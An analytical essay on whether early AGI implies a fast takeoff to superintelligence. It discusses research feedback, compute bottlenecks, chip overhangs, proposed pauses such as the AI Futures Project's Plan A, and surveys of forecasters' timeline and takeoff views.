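The main estimate for efficiency is a return of 1.07, which can be compared with *r*. The work AI did per unit of compute grew about 2.5-fold each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, and the return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors. If efficiency is the only constraint, the formula above gives a *b* of about 0.96. Tadepalli lists a central estimate of *r* from Forethought of 1.2, which gives a *b* of about 0.89. At that value, if the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about two years. But Forethought's range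 for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives values of *b* from 2.8, where progress soon stalls, down to 0.6.

Tadepalli's model doesn't include a date for AGI either, but explosions in it are more common when efficiency improves faster. They occur in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Faster progress in efficiency would presumably also bring AGI sooner, so a short timeline that resulted from it would be evidence of a fast takeoff.

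Hiring more researchers would also bring AGI sooner, but it wouldn't increase the efficiency gain from each doubling of research. If staff had tripled every year and efficiency had grown no faster than it did, the return would be only 0.84, and *b* would be about 1.14. An early AGI is therefore better evidence of a fast takeoff if companies reached it without enormous growth in staff.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

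A similar calculation can use existing AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour or compute. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

Raising the score by one point is estimated to take about 15% more effective compute. If doubling research doubles the efficiency of algorithms, the acceleration sustains itself only if each one-point improvement in AI makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, the speedup that Anthropic's engineers reported from using AI rose from almost none to fourfold. That is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is less than the required 15%.

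Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only part of research. However, the figure is an average, and it seems to be rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

This calculation doesn't include a date either, but it suggests why early AGI and a fast takeoff might go together. If the feedback becomes strong enough well before AGI, it makes AGI arrive sooner and is already speeding up progress when takeoff to superintelligence begins. If the feedback is still weak when AGI arrives, AI contributes less to progress before AGI, and takeoff probably begins more slowly.

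An important exception is a scenario that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, in which AI improves rapidly at narrow, easily checked work, such as making an algorithm run faster, while its broader abilities lag behind. An automated coder might then arrive very early and superintelligence much later. This possibility also counts against the correlation between coding and judgement that the AI Futures Project built into its model.

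GATE, a 2025 model from Epoch AI, covers the climb to AGI and the wider economy. Like Davidson's 2023 model, it starts from a required amount of training compute and has AI speed up research as it takes over more tasks. Its median inputs give AGI in 2034. Because the two models have similar structures, GATE should give the same two links between timelines and takeoff. AGI should come earlier in both cases, but the climb should be longer if only weaker AI becomes easier to build and shorter if AGI itself does. GATE is less informative about the step from AGI to superintelligence, which Epoch AI doesn't claim it models well.

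### Can a shortage of experiments stop the explosion?

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that millions of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips may have far more ideas than they can test. Economists ask whether extra researchers can substitute for scarce chips, for example by designing smaller and better experiments. If they can, progress can keep accelerating, but otherwise the number of experiments they can run limits the pace of research.

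In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how much compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion fairly implausible if the elasticity is below 1.

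Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58 when they counted all research compute alike. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, which take more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted only how many experiments of that size a company could run, the estimate fell to about zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up progress.

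The data can't show which version is right, as there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter much, but a ratio that changed over the decade could badly distort the result.

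Forethought accepts that costly experiments and months-long training runs could slow an explosion, but identifies possible ways around both. The AI Futures Project takes a middle position. In its original model, the elasticity of substitution between coding labour and experiment compute is about 0.87, so a shortage of chips eventually limits the gains from more coding, but better judgement can still speed up research.

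Whitfill and Wu hold everything except algorithms fixed, so they also leave out the date of AGI. But if large experiments are the bottleneck, the effect of a later AGI date depends on what caused the delay, just as it does for the number of AGI copies. In the earlier example, a company has 98 times as many chips after five years. If only a missing idea delayed AGI, the company can run 98 times as many full-size experiments, and takeoff could be much faster. If AGI was delayed because it needed 98 times as much training compute, each full-size experiment also needs 98 times as much, so the company can run no more of them than before.

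A stock of chips might also help in another way. As Gundlach and colleagues found, the most important improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*.

If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* alone to 100 changes nothing, but raising both to 100 increases capability to 10,000. An early AGI might therefore discover excellent algorithms but have to wait years for enough chips to benefit from them, while a late one could use them at once. This would support Kokotajlo's suspicion that late takeoffs could be extremely fast.

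However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build larger models every year. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well at their current scale.

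## Whether deliberately delaying AI makes the later takeoff faster

If AGI will come late, that is some evidence that it is hard to build, and so that takeoff will be slow. But a government that delays AGI, for example by banning large training runs, doesn't make it any harder to build. Chips, money and ideas may pile up while the ban lasts, and developers could use them all as soon as it ends. Whether a deliberate delay leads to a faster takeoff depends on what it allows to continue.

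### Altman's case for an early AGI

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. He argued that shorter timelines would make it easier for developers to coordinate, and would also leave less of a compute overhang, which would make a slow takeoff more likely.

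Altman's idea was to reach AGI early and then move carefully. In the same essay, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers should at some point agree to limit how quickly they increase the compute for new models. It also expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments.

Altman gave his reasons in a single sentence. In June 2023, Hadshar and Lintz tried to state the strongest version of the case in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. It has four premises:

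1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, because society has time to respond and developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and lawmakers can respond to what they see.
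4. People can get through short timelines and a slow takeoff safely, for instance because the leading developers would agree to slow down once tests revealed a danger.

Hadshar and Lintz weren't fully persuaded by the argument themselves. They accept that late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be even better, so the argument depends on its second premise.

They give two reasons for that premise. The first is that coordination might become harder. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading labs, all of them Western and most of them openly worried about the risks. With more time, there might be more labs, in more countries, with less cautious leaders. The second is that the chip overhang might be small now compared with later, when a new computing technology or a surge in investment could suddenly increase the supply of chips. Regulation could also enlarge the overhang, since a ban on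 large training runs would leave developers with chips they weren't allowed to use for such runs.

The overhang affects how fast developers could go, and coordination affects how far below that speed they choose to stay. One reader objected that a company can't choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. On that view, OpenAI could bring AGI forward and still get a fast takeoff.

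### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a post from the next day, pointed out that this would add to the overhang he had claimed to worry about. The post predicted that he would never raise that much, but even 1% of it would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote that nobody can try to multiply investment in hardware and also say that they must hurry because of the danger of an overhang.

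The criticism is sound if Altman's argument was about the total number of chips. A developer that brings AGI forward by using more of the existing chips makes a fast takeoff harder, because it has less room to increase its compute later. If it raises its share from 5% to 20%, taking over the rest would increase its compute only fivefold, instead of 20-fold. Paying for new factories that double the world's stock doesn't have this effect. If the developer still uses 5% of the chips, it can still increase its compute 20-fold, and it starts with twice as much.

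An engineer who works on AI chips defended the plan in an online discussion. In his view, the danger is that chips spread everywhere for other purposes while nobody tries to build AGI. If every new chip goes straight into running AI, developers learn from each small step and no surplus goes unused. He added that designers tailor chips to today's models, so a very different kind of AI might run badly on them.

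But a company can still switch busy chips to a much better AI, unless that AI needs different hardware.

The post's author later noted that OpenAI had secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. Altman's public statements had also changed. *Thanks For the Memos*, a commentary on his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, quotes him as writing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. Here he counts the takeoff from an earlier point than in his 2023 claim, so the remark is weak evidence of whether he still expects a slow climb from AGI to superintelligence.

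The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls Altman's argument an excuse and says his later rush to build more hardware showed that it was one. It also rejects the argument itself. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, as was the industrial revolution, but both were too fast for other animals to adapt. A modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if developers had used every available chip all along. This is compatible with the claim that a larger overhang makes takeoff faster still, but it means that removing the overhang might not be enough to make takeoff slow.

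### A century overnight and a twenty-year sleep

In the same discussion of the chip plans, one participant seemed to think that almost anything that made AGI arrive sooner would make takeoff slower. Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a brain-like method, answered with two thought experiments.

In one scenario, all the technological, economic and intellectual progress of the next century happens overnight. Extremely powerful AGI would arrive tomorrow after a one-day takeoff, so AGI would come much sooner and takeoff would be much faster.

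In the other scenario, everyone on Earth goes into hibernation in 2024, wakes up in 2044 and carries on from the same point. AGI comes twenty years later, but takeoff lasts just as long as it would have otherwise. But Byrnes added that if takeoff has already started when people fall asleep, the hibernation makes it twenty years longer.

Takeoff isn't always slower when AGI is brought forward, or faster when it is delayed. Byrnes concluded that anyone who hopes to slow takeoff by speeding things up must have some bottleneck in mind, and should speed up everything else so that little is left to improve once the bottleneck is removed. Many people who expect today's methods to lead to AGI think the bottleneck is chips, so by this reasoning they should avoid speeding up chip production.

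### What a delay stops

Real proposals for delaying AI would stop some kinds of progress but not others, and the following example compares several. Suppose that AGI needs 100 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, and that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks needs four times as much as that run. Suppose also that the total computing power of the world's chips grows 2.5-fold a year, that developers use a constant share of it for training, and that algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 6.25-fold a year (2.5 × 2.5).

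| What stops | AGI arrives after | Time from 20% of tasks to AGI | World's chips at AGI (now = 1) | Efficiency of algorithms at AGI (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 10 | 10 |
| Growth of training runs, for 4 years | 4 years | 2.5 years | 39 | 39 |
| Growth of training runs and progress in algorithms, for 4 years | 4.5 years | 0.5 years | 62 | 1.6 |
| Chip production, until AGI | 5 years | 3.5 years | 1 | 100 |
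| Algorithm research, until AGI | 5 years | 3.5 years | 100 | 1 |
| Everything, for 4 years | 6.5 years | 1.8 years | 10 | 10 |

The example leaves out the help AI gives researchers and the time it takes to train a model. It also assumes that no chips wear out.

**A cap on training runs** limits how many calculations developers can use to train a model, but the world keeps making chips while the cap lasts. The number of chips multiplies by 2.5 each year, so after four years there are 39 times as many. When the cap ends, developers can use them at once, which leads to catch-up growth, unusually fast progress that makes up for lost time.

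If algorithms also don't improve during the cap, AI is no better after four years than at the start. The next training run then has 39 times as much effective compute, which is two years of ordinary progress in one step. It takes AI past the level of 20% of tasks and much of the way to AGI, which follows six months later. The four-year cap delays AGI by only two years and cuts the time from 20% of tasks to AGI by more than two thirds.

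A reader of Hadshar and Lintz described the same tradeoff for a shorter pause of six months. If chips and algorithms contribute about equally to progress, and only chips keep improving during the pause, three months of progress will have built up by the end. The world gets six more months with today's AI but three fewer months with more powerful AI.

If algorithms instead keep improving during the cap, the cap makes takeoff slower before AGI and faster after it. AI reaches the 20% level while the cap is still in force, then takes longer to reach AGI than it would have with no cap. But effective compute jumps when the cap ends, and the first training run after it has about 15 times as much as AGI needs. If superintelligence needs 1,000 times as much as AGI, this jump shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence from 3.8 years at the ordinary pace to 2.3 years.

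A real cap would probably fall between these two cases. Researchers could keep looking for better algorithms, but they couldn't test them on larger models, where the most important improvements have had the largest effect. Investors might also buy fewer chips if nobody could train on them. If the world's stock of chips grew by only 50% a year during the cap, it would be five times as large after four years, instead of 39 times. Governments could also raise the cap in steps. If they doubled it every three months, developers would need about 16 months to use a 39-fold surplus.

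AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found little evidence of large catch-up growth. However, few of those technologies could have used a stockpile as easily as AI can use chips, since a developer can train a larger model without inventing anything new.

**A halt on chip production** delays AGI in the example by as much as a halt on algorithm research, but AGI arrives with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had. By then, researchers have made algorithms 100 times as efficient as today's. If the limit is again 10,000 times today's efficiency, algorithms can improve only another hundredfold after AGI, compared with a thousandfold if nothing had been halted. Labs would also have spent years bidding for the existing chips, which would leave them less room to increase spending. All of this points to a slower takeoff, both before and after AGI.

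The delay could be much longer than the table suggests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, presumably because researchers learn from experiments that need chips. If each doubling of efficiency took twice as long, AGI in the example would arrive after ten years, and the time from 20% of tasks to AGI would be seven years.

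If chip factories merely stand idle during the halt, new chips could start to arrive during the takeoff that follows. One reader of the AI Futures Project's latest scenario proposed that governments should instead destroy the factories and their machines, and guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. China's experience makes that guess plausible. According to another reader, China has been trying to build the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine since about 2019, had a prototype by 2025 and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028.

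Under **a halt on algorithm research**, AGI arrives when the world has 100 times as many chips as today but the same algorithms. The climb to AGI is slow because only chips are improving. If the halt ends when AGI arrives, AGI has plenty of chips to run on and can still make algorithms up to 10,000 times as efficient. This delay is the most likely to produce a very fast climb from AGI to superintelligence.

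A ban on using new algorithms would make the later takeoff even faster than a ban on looking for them would. Researchers would keep finding improvements that nobody could legally apply, and a developer that broke the rules could apply them all at once.

**A halt on everything**, as in Byrnes's hibernation example, would leave the speed of takeoff unchanged. No government could arrange this exactly. Chips wear out, perhaps after about five years of heavy use, and research teams break up, so AI development might resume from a lower point than where it stopped. But people would probably keep improving computers for other purposes, which would make the halt more like a cap on training runs.

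### Why one surplus replaces another

A simple model from the online debate about pausing AI formalizes this trade-off. It adds the logarithms of investment, calculations per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. An explosive takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level, equivalent to 10<sup>36</sup> calculations. Each quantity also has an upper limit, and its overhang is the remaining distance to that limit.

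Takeoff always starts at the same total progress across algorithms, chips and spending, so if a pause slows algorithms, chips or spending must have advanced further by the time takeoff starts. This leaves more room to improve algorithms and less room to improve chips or raise spending. The model assumes that the overhang in algorithms is the largest and that AI can use it up the fastest, so the pause makes takeoff faster.

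The same reasoning applies to spending more money early, which works against Altman's claim. When developers in the model used up their room for extra investment three times as fast before takeoff, the top speed of takeoff rose by about 10%. Larger training runs also leave developers with more chips to run AI researchers on afterwards. With this effect included, the top speed more than doubled. The modeller chose many of the numbers arbitrarily and regards the results as illustrations.

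In the model, early spending has this effect only if AGI comes soon. If AGI is far off and developers would reach the spending limit anyway, spending more now makes no difference to takeoff. One reader thought the model undervalued early spending because it treats the room for investment as fixed. That room grows every year as the world spends more on AI chips, so using it up sooner gives it less time to grow.

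Both sides could be right about different delays. Spending more on existing chips stops the surplus of unused chips from growing, but it also brings AGI sooner, when researchers have had less time to improve algorithms and more improvements are left for AGI to find. Those improvements matter more than the unused chips if AGI could find them within months, but less if it would need years.

### A pause in the middle of takeoff

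Most of these delays come before AGI. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, puts the most important pause after AGI. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not made a deal to slow down.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the chip supply and inspect each other's data centres. They let AI improve up to a limit that rises over time, and in the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people. Billions of these AIs then work on making superintelligence safe, and an intelligence explosion follows in 2040. Alexander says that the 2040 date is partly for the sake of the story, and that the AIs could wait until 2100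 if they needed to.

As long as the deal holds, people deliberately stretch the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence over years. This falls under Byrnes's exception, because a pause that begins during takeoff makes it longer.

However, the deal lets chips accumulate while it holds back algorithms. The AI Futures Project designed it this way because it thinks progress through more compute is safer than progress through better algorithms, and each side can undo that progress by destroying the other's chips. Relying on compute also protects the deal against secret projects. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The scenario gives a secret Chinese project the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Such a project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence if progress depends mainly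 on compute, but it could copy algorithmic advances.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates how fast an intelligence explosion would be if the deal broke down. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that began in 2033 would therefore be 25 times as fast as one in 2030 (5 × 5), and one in 2040 would be about 600 times as fast (5<sup>4</sup> = 625). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

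A single country that broke the deal would have only some of those chips. In the scenario, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, so its own supply grows about 4,400-fold instead of 10,000-fold. By the same rule, an American explosion would be about 350 times as fast as in 2030, which would still shorten a year to about a day.

The estimate is more sensitive to how much research speeds up with more chips. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, 10,000 times as much compute would make the explosion 100 times as fast, so it would take three or four days instead of a year. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many chips there are. Nobody knows how much of an explosion would consist of such experiments, so the one-day figure is much less certain than the conclusion that takeoff would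 be faster.

Davidson also considers the possibility that a compute shortage would have prevented any explosion in 2030. In that case, the deal could cause a fast takeoff that would not otherwise have happened.

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem and designed the deal to deter violations. The deal puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each country can destroy the other's, and the chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted messages. Davidson doubts that this would work, because the other country might need days to notice a violation, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. Retaliating would also mean losing its own data centres, when it could join the race instead.

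He leans towards the opposite plan, which is to stop building chips and factories and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave much less to fuel a sudden explosion. It would also be easier to reverse, because governments can build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. A reader of the scenario preferred controlling chips because inspectors can count factories, whereas he didn't think regulators could slow progress in algorithms by more than half.

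Kokotajlo replied to a stricter version of this plan, in which governments dismantle the chip industry. He thought it might be as good as the scenario's plan or better, but he worried that by 2040 a secret project with 100,000 chips might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research. The takeoff that followed would be slower than one with 10,000 times as much compute, but the rest of the world would have few chips for catching up.

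## Why short timelines and fast takeoff are usually held together

People hold all four combinations of early or late AGI with a fast or slow takeoff. Short timelines and fast takeoff can seem inseparable because many people learned of both forecasts through the work of Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon and superintelligence soon after. Hardly anyone has measured how often people hold both beliefs.

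### Who holds which combination

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of early AGI with a fast takeoff. In its scenario, AI agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, reaches superintelligence by early 2028 and automates most of the economy by about 2029.

The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028. Even within this small team, members with later medians, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, also thought automation would go more slowly.

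In November 2026 the group's forecast returned to 2027. The testing organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself had caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year.

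Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, who popularised the term "slow takeoff", expects very rapid progress very soon.

In an early 2026 essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI within years but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. Some of them, she writes, see AGI as the next innovation that will keep the richest economies growing at 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps raise that rate by half a percentage point. Ten years ago, such people would have said that AGI was a century away. Now both sides say "soon", which hides how much they disagree about what happens next. But Cotra doesn't name anyone who holds this view or estimate how many people do.

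Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, come close to combining short timelines with a slow takeoff. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take time to change. For example, AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster way to run them. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025.

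They aren't a perfect example, because they don't give a date for AGI and they expect AI's impact to be slow, which could be true even if superintelligence followed AGI within months. They also have doubts about AI's abilities. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

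Steven Byrnes thinks AGI could arrive late and still have a fast takeoff. He thinks superintelligence might not arrive until about 2050, but would follow quickly once his brain-like method began to work.

The typical AI researcher of 2023 is the clearest example of someone who expected late AGI and a slow takeoff. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of machines reaching that level, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

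### What surveys show about the link

Grace and colleagues asked researchers when human-level machines would arrive and how fast they would improve afterward. Their main results give the answers to each question separately, so we can't tell from them whether the researchers who expected human-level machines early also expected fast improvement.

In the 2016 survey, researchers gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, 45 years away. In the 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance was 24 years away. Over the same period, the median chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of that milestone stayed at 10%, and the chance within thirty years rose only from 50% to 60%. This hints that researchers don't tie the two forecasts closely together, since we might otherwise expect a larger change. But the surveys reached different people, and medians can stay the same while individual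 answers become more closely linked.

Any person-by-person comparison of the answers also has to account for how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely human-level machines were by certain years, and asked others in which year the chance would reach a certain level. The first group put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. This difference has nothing to do with takeoff, so mixing the two groups would make any real link between timelines and takeoff views look weaker.

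The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In its April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

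The institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, but not how long AI would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that the impact would be at least comparable to agriculture's. Their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance that it comes this century, times a 25% chance of it coming by 2039 if so). Some of them therefore seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of AGI, as in a gradual takeoff. The comparison is rough because the 35% is an average while the AGI forecasts are medians, and because a majority of the panel might take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

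Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey about AI speeding up its own development. Its questions covered things that such a speedup might affect, including scores on hard programming problems and AI companies' value per employee, but again not the length of takeoff.

In *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts wrote that he had the impression that AI safety researchers' answers to many different questions, including those on timelines and takeoff, were correlated. He checked several random pairs of questions in AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers and saw no correlation. A few random pairs are weak evidence about timelines and takeoff in particular. In the comments, Kokotajlo pointed to a poll and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and said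 he was surprised that people's views weren't more strongly correlated.

No published survey seems to report both timeline and takeoff forecasts for the same people. The idea that people who expect short timelines usually also expect a fast takeoff is based mainly on the writing of prominent forecasters, who may not be typical.

### Possible reasons for the pairing

Several explanations could account for the pairing where it does occur. They overlap, but each predicts something that the others don't:

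| Why people might hold both beliefs | What we would then expect to find |
|---|---|
| They think AGI is easy to build | The link fades or reverses among people who agree about how hard AGI is |
| They think AGI needs only a few decisive insights | People who expect a fast takeoff are very unsure of the date, and many of them allow for a late one |
| "Short" and "fast" sound like one idea | The link shrinks once someone explains the difference |
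| They measure takeoff from today's AI | The link shrinks when the same people measure from AGI instead |
| They learned both beliefs from the same people | Other beliefs from the same source come along too, even without a logical connection |

In a 2022 reply to Heninger, Kokotajlo gave **easy AGI** as his reason for linking short timelines with fast takeoff. He agreed that a slow takeoff also makes AGI arrive sooner, but thought this effect was too weak to reverse the overall link.

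He believed Christiano agreed, and recalled him saying something like "if it happens by 2030 it's probably gonna be a crazy fast takeoff". If that memory is right, Christiano linked short timelines to a fast takeoff at least four years before announcing that he expected very rapid progress very soon. That would suggest Christiano inferred one from the other rather than adopting both at once.

The general pace of progress is a similar common cause. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was improving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In that scenario, takeoff lasts through 2027, as AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of takeoff become 32, and the 12 months of takeoff become about 18. Takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting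 later and lasting longer. This assumes that whatever is slowing progress now will still be slowing it during takeoff.

METR's estimate moved forecasts the other way. AI that already speeds up research brings full automation nearer and is also a reason to expect fast progress afterwards. But in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that Anthropic's progress accelerated partly because the company had more compute for experiments. To the extent that he is right, the acceleration is weaker evidence that AI can keep speeding itself up. AGI might still come early if compute keeps growing, but we would have less reason to expect a software intelligence explosion after it.

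The forecasters at the AI Futures Project don't always move their timeline and takeoff forecasts together, as their updates earlier in 2026 showed. They would be unlikely to separate the two if they were simply confusing them.

Expecting AI progress to come from **decisive insights** explains the belief in a fast takeoff better than the belief in a short timeline, because nobody can predict when those insights will come. It also doesn't fit Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026 until they can take over research.

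A variant of this explanation might apply to some other people. Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts, commenting on Heninger's post, described a common view that current lines of research will lead to AGI by default, with relatively little warning. Someone who believes that AGI needs no new ideas, but that AI will become useful only at the last moment, would expect AGI to arrive both soon and suddenly.

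**People do confuse the words.** When Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that slower takeoff causes shorter timelines, a reader asked whether he had meant faster takeoff. He hadn't, but the sentence looks like a mistake to someone new to the subject.

Survey questions can contain the same confusion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects to a question that asked people to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios, all describing the world at the end of 2030. Someone who expected AI to stall until 2035 and then go from AGI to superintelligence in a month would have had to choose slow progress. The question combines timelines with takeoff speed, so its results can't show whether people connect the two. These examples show that the confusion occurs, but we don't know how common it is.

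Measuring takeoff from today's AI makes almost any early arrival of superintelligence look fast. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2029 and superintelligence in 2035, while another expects AGI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046. The first forecaster expects the slower takeoff if it is measured from AGI (six years versus one), but the faster takeoff if it is measured from the AI of late 2026 (about nine years versus about twenty).

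Short timelines and fast takeoff also go together when people use "timelines" to mean the date of superintelligence. Suppose two people agree AGI will arrive in 2029, but one expects superintelligence a year later and the other fifteen years later. Their timelines for superintelligence are 2030 and 2044. The person who expects a fast takeoff has the shorter timeline only because the timeline includes the takeoff.

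This seems to account for part of the disagreement in November 2026. Tadepalli writes that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts at everything. They think obstacles outside AI research, such as the need to collect data in other fields, will delay AI. METR measured only progress towards automating AI research, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds about that step. They could accept that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 and still expect AI to take much longer to match experts in other fields.

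**People may learn both beliefs from the same source**, because the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, presents them together. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland said that moving the scenario's events to 2028 or 2029, or making its takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of work. The team therefore changed little, even as some of their own views moved. Readers saw one date and one speed, although the team's forecasts covered a wide range of both.

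Heninger suggests a test for this kind of influence. If people answer specific questions from a general mood about AI, their answers should correlate even where the questions have no obvious connection. Korzekwa thought he saw some of this in people who expect AGI to arrive with little warning. He noticed that they also tend to be confident that computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the usual rate, which doesn't follow from the rest of their view. But another commenter said that his own answers were correlated because they came from one underlying model of how AI works. People who reason well from the same evidence should also agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that they copied one another.

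Easy AGI and strong feedback are the best-supported explanations for forecasters who publish their reasoning, since these forecasters give those reasons and mostly update their forecasts as the reasons imply. For everyone else, the choice of start and end points may matter just as much, because it links short timelines to fast takeoff arithmetically, even for people with no view about how hard AGI is to build.

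### When it makes sense to hold both

A forecaster can coherently expect both early AGI and a fast takeoff if the same belief supports both. Suppose she thinks that AI already makes research 1.7 times as fast, and that each improvement in AI will raise this figure further. She therefore expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029. If she then learns that extra chips caused most of the recent acceleration, she should expect a longer takeoff and probably a later AGI as well.

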